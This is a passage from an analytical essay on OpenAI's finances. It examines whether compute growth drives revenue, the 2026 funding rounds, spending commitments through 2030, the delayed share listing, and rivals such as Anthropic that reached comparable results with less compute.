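Measured this way, OpenAI's capacity grew about 17 times while revenue grew 10 times, so revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 ranges from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, but even the low figure is 12 times the central estimate for 2023. The close match in Friar's post therefore depends on measuring compute in gigawatts.

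Gigawatts are closer to what OpenAI has to pay for, since a data center's cost depends heavily on its size, while H100-equivalents are closer to the amount of arithmetic a laboratory can do, which is what the compute-centric theory is about. The fall in revenue per H100-equivalent is harmless if computing power got cheaper at least as quickly. But Altman's argument requires value to grow clearly faster than resources, and neither column shows that. Revenue grew about as fast as gigawatts and more slowly than H100-equivalents.

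The match is also less exact than it looks. The 0.2 gigawatt figure could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, so power may have grown anywhere from 7 to 13 times. OpenAI has also given conflicting figures for its 2024 revenue. In its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was generating $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024. That is $4 billion a year, while Friar's figure was $6 billion. OpenAI may have rounded down, or Friar may have annualized an unusually good month. If $4 billion is right, revenue would have doubled in a year when capacity tripled, then grown fivefold in a year when capacity tripled again.

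Each series has only three data points, which show little more than that both quantities tripled twice. Any other quantity that tripled every year would fit OpenAI's revenue just as well.

### Which one causes the other

Friar went beyond correlation and wrote that OpenAI firmly believed more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That could be true if OpenAI had to limit use or delay products because it lacked chips, since extra chips would then have earned money at once.

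However, revenue also leads to compute. A company with fast-growing sales can persuade investors to pay for more data centers, and it then has to run its models for the new customers. Buying more compute does not by itself bring in customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic moved to secure more compute in response to rapidly growing demand for its models.

OpenAI's split of compute between research and customers makes the relationship between compute and revenue harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Inference compute therefore grew even faster than total compute, which grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while annualized revenue grew a little over threefold. If inference took 40 percent of compute in 2024, for example, it grew about 5.6-fold. Some of that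 compute served people who use ChatGPT for free, and reasoning models use more tokens for each answer, so inference can grow without sales growing.

The half that went to research has a much longer path to revenue. OpenAI has to turn compute into a better model, turn that model into a better product, and find customers who will pay for the difference. Friar herself described a weakness in this process after the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, when she wrote about a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and the value that organizations get from it (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). Two months later, OpenAI wrote that as models improve, the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability. If customers aren't using what models can already do, a more capable model will not automatically bring in more money. Better software and training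 for customers might earn more, and they need far fewer chips.

A late data center would provide a better test. If a builder finishes a site six months behind schedule because a transformer or grid connection is missing, the delay has nothing to do with demand for ChatGPT. If revenue growth fell during the delay and jumped when the site opened, that would be good evidence that a shortage of chips had been limiting OpenAI's growth. OpenAI has the records to run this test. In July 2026 Friar listed how quickly new capacity becomes productive and how efficiently OpenAI uses it among her key questions, but she didn't publish the figures needed to answer them.

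In her January post, Friar wrote that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes follows it. This is more believable than a claim that one directly tracks the other. It also means OpenAI has at times had more compute than its customers needed.

### The $122 billion round

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Under the heading "Compute is a strategic advantage", it described a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, better models lead to better products, better products bring in more customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

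The valuation was about 14 times the $60 billion of revenue that OpenAI had projected for 2027, according to Warren's account of its internal figures. Investors had paid a similar multiple in October 2024. OpenAI's valuation had since grown more than fivefold, mainly because investors expected proportionally more revenue.

Most of the $122 billion came from three companies. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so OpenAI could count on at most $87 billion without meeting either condition.

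Amazon and Nvidia supplied about two thirds of the round, and both sell computing power or chips to OpenAI. A supplier can gain from such an investment even if the shares do badly, because some of its money comes back as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence that compute produces profits for OpenAI than the same sum from pension funds would be. Outside investors also took part, including individuals who invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

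OpenAI needed the money because it spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in only $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It spent about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. Its total spending was more than 1,000 times what it had been in 2017.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, the figure Brockman gave in court in May. Epoch AI calls this roughly triple the 2025 compute budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, or about 72 cents per dollar spent on compute, compared with roughly 78 cents in 2025. These figures are too rough to establish a decline, but they give no sign that revenue is growing faster than compute spending.

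A supporter could fairly object that research brings in revenue later. Revenue for 2026 is more than twice the compute budget for 2025. Growth explains part of that ratio, since next year's revenue will look large beside this year's costs at any company whose sales nearly triple. The half of the budget spent on inference also has to bring in its revenue in the same year, because customers use the answers as OpenAI produces them.

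OpenAI still needs outside money to pay for its compute. In 2026, $36 billion from customers would leave $14 billion of its compute bill unpaid, even before the cost of staff and marketing. Revenue can start to finance growth in compute only when it exceeds the combined cost of serving customers and research, which OpenAI does not expect for several years.

### Commitments and forecasts through 2030

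OpenAI's plans for spending on compute appear in the press as several very different totals, which cover different periods and different things.

| Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | planned infrastructure deals, as of late 2025 | about eight years |
| $600 billion | target for compute, given to investors in February 2026 | to 2030 |
| $665 billion | signed purchase commitments, mostly for compute, reported in June 2026 | not stated |
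| $856 billion | computing power and infrastructure, in a July 2026 presentation | 2026 to 2030 |

OpenAI described the February target as scaling back its plans. Stan (2026), using figures from the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, put the total about 43 percent higher. Stan cautioned that the February figure may have covered compute alone, in which case part of the increase reflects a change of definition.

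The $1.4 trillion comes to $175 billion a year over eight years, and the $856 billion comes to $171 billion a year over five. If the February target also covered 2026 to 2030, it came to $120 billion a year. By July, OpenAI had returned to about the pace it planned in 2025.

The same presentation included a forecast that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an increase of 77 percent a year. At a steady growth rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the cost of compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expected its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, to be negative $278 billion over the period, so it would have to find roughly that much elsewhere.

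In May it had forecast a shortfall of about $305 billion, so its expected cash needs fell while its expected spending on compute rose. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, which OpenAI pays for later through rent.

If OpenAI still earned about $10 billion per gigawatt, as in Friar's figures, the $350 billion in revenue forecast for 2030 would take about 35 gigawatts, 18 times what it had at the end of 2025. It would need less if it earned more from each gigawatt, and OpenAI wrote in March that it expected to do so as models improve and more businesses use them. But revenue per gigawatt hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, so the forecast depends on either revenue per gigawatt starting to rise or an enormous amount of construction.

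### Doubts about the returns

In her letter of January 28, 2026, Warren argued that OpenAI's plans left a gap of up to $300 billion between commitments and revenue. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, then subtracted the total of $1.1 trillion from the $1.4 trillion in commitments. Her calculation leaves out revenue from 2026 and 2027, which would have narrowed the gap to about $210 billion on the forecasts she cited. It also leaves out salaries and all other costs, which would widen the gap.

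OpenAI's July forecasts would close her gap. If revenue grew steadily to $350 billion in 2030 and then stayed there through 2033, it would total about $1.8 trillion over the eight years. The dispute is therefore about whether revenue will grow tenfold in four years. OpenAI's recent one-year forecasts have, if anything, been too low. It beat its projection for 2025 and raised its expectation for 2026 from $30 billion to $36 billion. That record is modest evidence for a five-year forecast, since a rival or a recession would have much more time to reduce revenue.

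Warren also objected to who would lose if the forecasts were wrong. She wrote that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it, leaving companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle less financially stable while OpenAI showed little debt. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, described the same pattern using OpenAI's financial statements, which The Information had reviewed. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, but it had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet as debt.

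Some of the deals were also circular. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of systems from Nvidia, which promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it bought them. OpenAI committed to buy another $300 billion of cloud services from Oracle. If one company in such a chain can't pay, the others lose both a customer and an investor.

In November 2025, Friar told an interviewer that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for chip financing. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Warren was not satisfied, because OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a 35 percent tax credit to AI data centers and to consider grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of equipment such as grid components.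 Altman had ruled out a rescue of OpenAI but not aid to the whole industry, which would also benefit OpenAI.

### OpenAI's replies

Friar answered in January that OpenAI commits capital in stages, "against real demand signals", and writes flexibility into its contracts. It rents most of its computers to avoid "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". This is a sensible way to limit risk, but OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments is more than 18 times the revenue it expects for 2026. How well the policy protects OpenAI depends on how many of those commitments it can cancel or postpone and at what price, and it has published neither.

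By the summer Friar was putting much more weight on efficiency. On July 31, 2026, she wrote for OpenAI that the goal was "not simply more compute, bigger models, or lower token prices" but more useful intelligence within people's reach, and that the objective was not to build the most infrastructure. Nine years earlier, Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI had changed how it justified the spending but had not reduced it. That July it was showing a partner plans to spend $856 billion.

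Her July post came a day after OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by four fifths and the price of another, Terra, by one fifth. Customers would have to use Luna five times as much for it to bring in the same revenue. In August, Friar (2026) explained in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* why she expected usage to rise. She cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes so many new uses worthwhile that total consumption rises.

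The paradox may well apply to AI, since Altman had also observed that lower prices lead to much more use. But it concerns consumption, and revenue can fall even as consumption rises. If use quadruples after an 80 percent price cut, revenue falls by a fifth. Profit also depends on costs, and the 20 percent saving from better serving software was far smaller than the cut in Luna's price. Either OpenAI had found other savings on that model or it was accepting a smaller margin to win customers.

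The August post also introduced Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own design, which runs trained models. On a public benchmark, it processed more text per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. If the chip works as well in OpenAI's data centers, it will lower the cost of running models and reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia. Friar's measure of success had become "useful intelligence per dollar". That is a much better target for a business than gigawatts, and a laboratory with less compute can compete on it.

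### The postponed share listing

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document that American regulators review before a company sells shares to the public. A stock-market listing would let OpenAI raise money from far more investors, who would see its accounts before buying shares. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI had not decided on the timing and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

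In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman also pointed to 2027 and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The delay may be expensive, because going public is one of two events that would release Amazon's remaining $35 billion.

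OpenAI turned to private investors again instead. It wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion and investors offered $1.2 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that in early November the company closed the first $11 billion of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had originally aimed to raise up to $30 billion. By November 12 it had raised $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

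Investors were still paying nearly 50 percent more for OpenAI than in March, so they had not abandoned the case for compute. But $15 billion would cover less than four months of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026, and Reuters reported that sentiment toward AI companies had cooled over the previous month. A company that relies on outside money to pay for computers can run short of funds if investors become nervous, even if its models improve as predicted.

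### Rivals with less compute

Claim 3 is that the laboratory with the most compute will lead. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which include 90 percent ranges, allow a comparison of the five largest American developers by total compute.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
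| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was well behind. Yet by August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to Dina. It also overtook OpenAI in valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, less than half of OpenAI's valuation in March. Its valuation was $965 billion when it filed for its own listing around the start of June, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). In November some investors valued the planned listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of $2 trillion but still above OpenAI's $1.25 trillion.

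This counts against the argument that compute brings in revenue, since the company with less compute earned more from it. The comparison is imperfect because the compute estimates are eight months older than the revenue figures. Anthropic added capacity in between and may have had as much as OpenAI by August. Even so, Anthropic had to grow from a smaller base, and a decisive compute advantage for OpenAI should have prevented that growth.

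Altman's own formula explains why OpenAI's lead was worth so little. OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic, and

log₁₀(1.46) ≈ 0.16,

so the extra compute was worth about a sixth of the gain from a tenfold increase. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumes for algorithms, a rival could make up the difference with about four months of progress. The logarithm makes compute a reliable way to improve a model and a poor way to stay ahead of a competitor who has nearly as much. The near tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is about what one would expect between laboratories of similar size.

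SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the least compute of the five, although it had carried out the largest known training run of 2025, for Grok 4. Its parent company, SpaceX, has since expanded its data centers quickly and rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. If a developer mainly lacked compute, SpaceX would have good reason to keep it all. Renting also lets a laboratory with many customers obtain computers that someone else built, so the current ranking by compute may partly be a result of earlier success.

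All five developers had the equivalent of more than half a million H100s, over five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, so this evidence does not show that a laboratory with very little compute could compete with them. It fits well with a weaker version of claim 3, in which a developer needs a huge amount of compute to be among the leaders, but having somewhat more than the others does not put it first. That version also fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explained most of the performance of the best models.

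The same distinction applies to claim 4, that OpenAI must raise capital on a scale no charity can. Anthropic competed with less compute than OpenAI, but it raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, more than 200 times what donors had given OpenAI as a nonprofit. Google and Meta can pay from the profits of older businesses, which OpenAI does not have. OpenAI needed to raise tens of billions of dollars to remain among the leading developers, but Anthropic's success with less compute does not show that OpenAI needed $856 billion.

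Part of the present need also arises because OpenAI became a business. The founders wanted computers for research in 2017, but in 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users. A laboratory that did the same research and sold nothing would have needed only the other half, which cost about $8 billion or $9 billion that year. Donors would not have covered that either, but it is a small fraction of what OpenAI now asks investors to finance. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, whose revenue was meant to fund the research.
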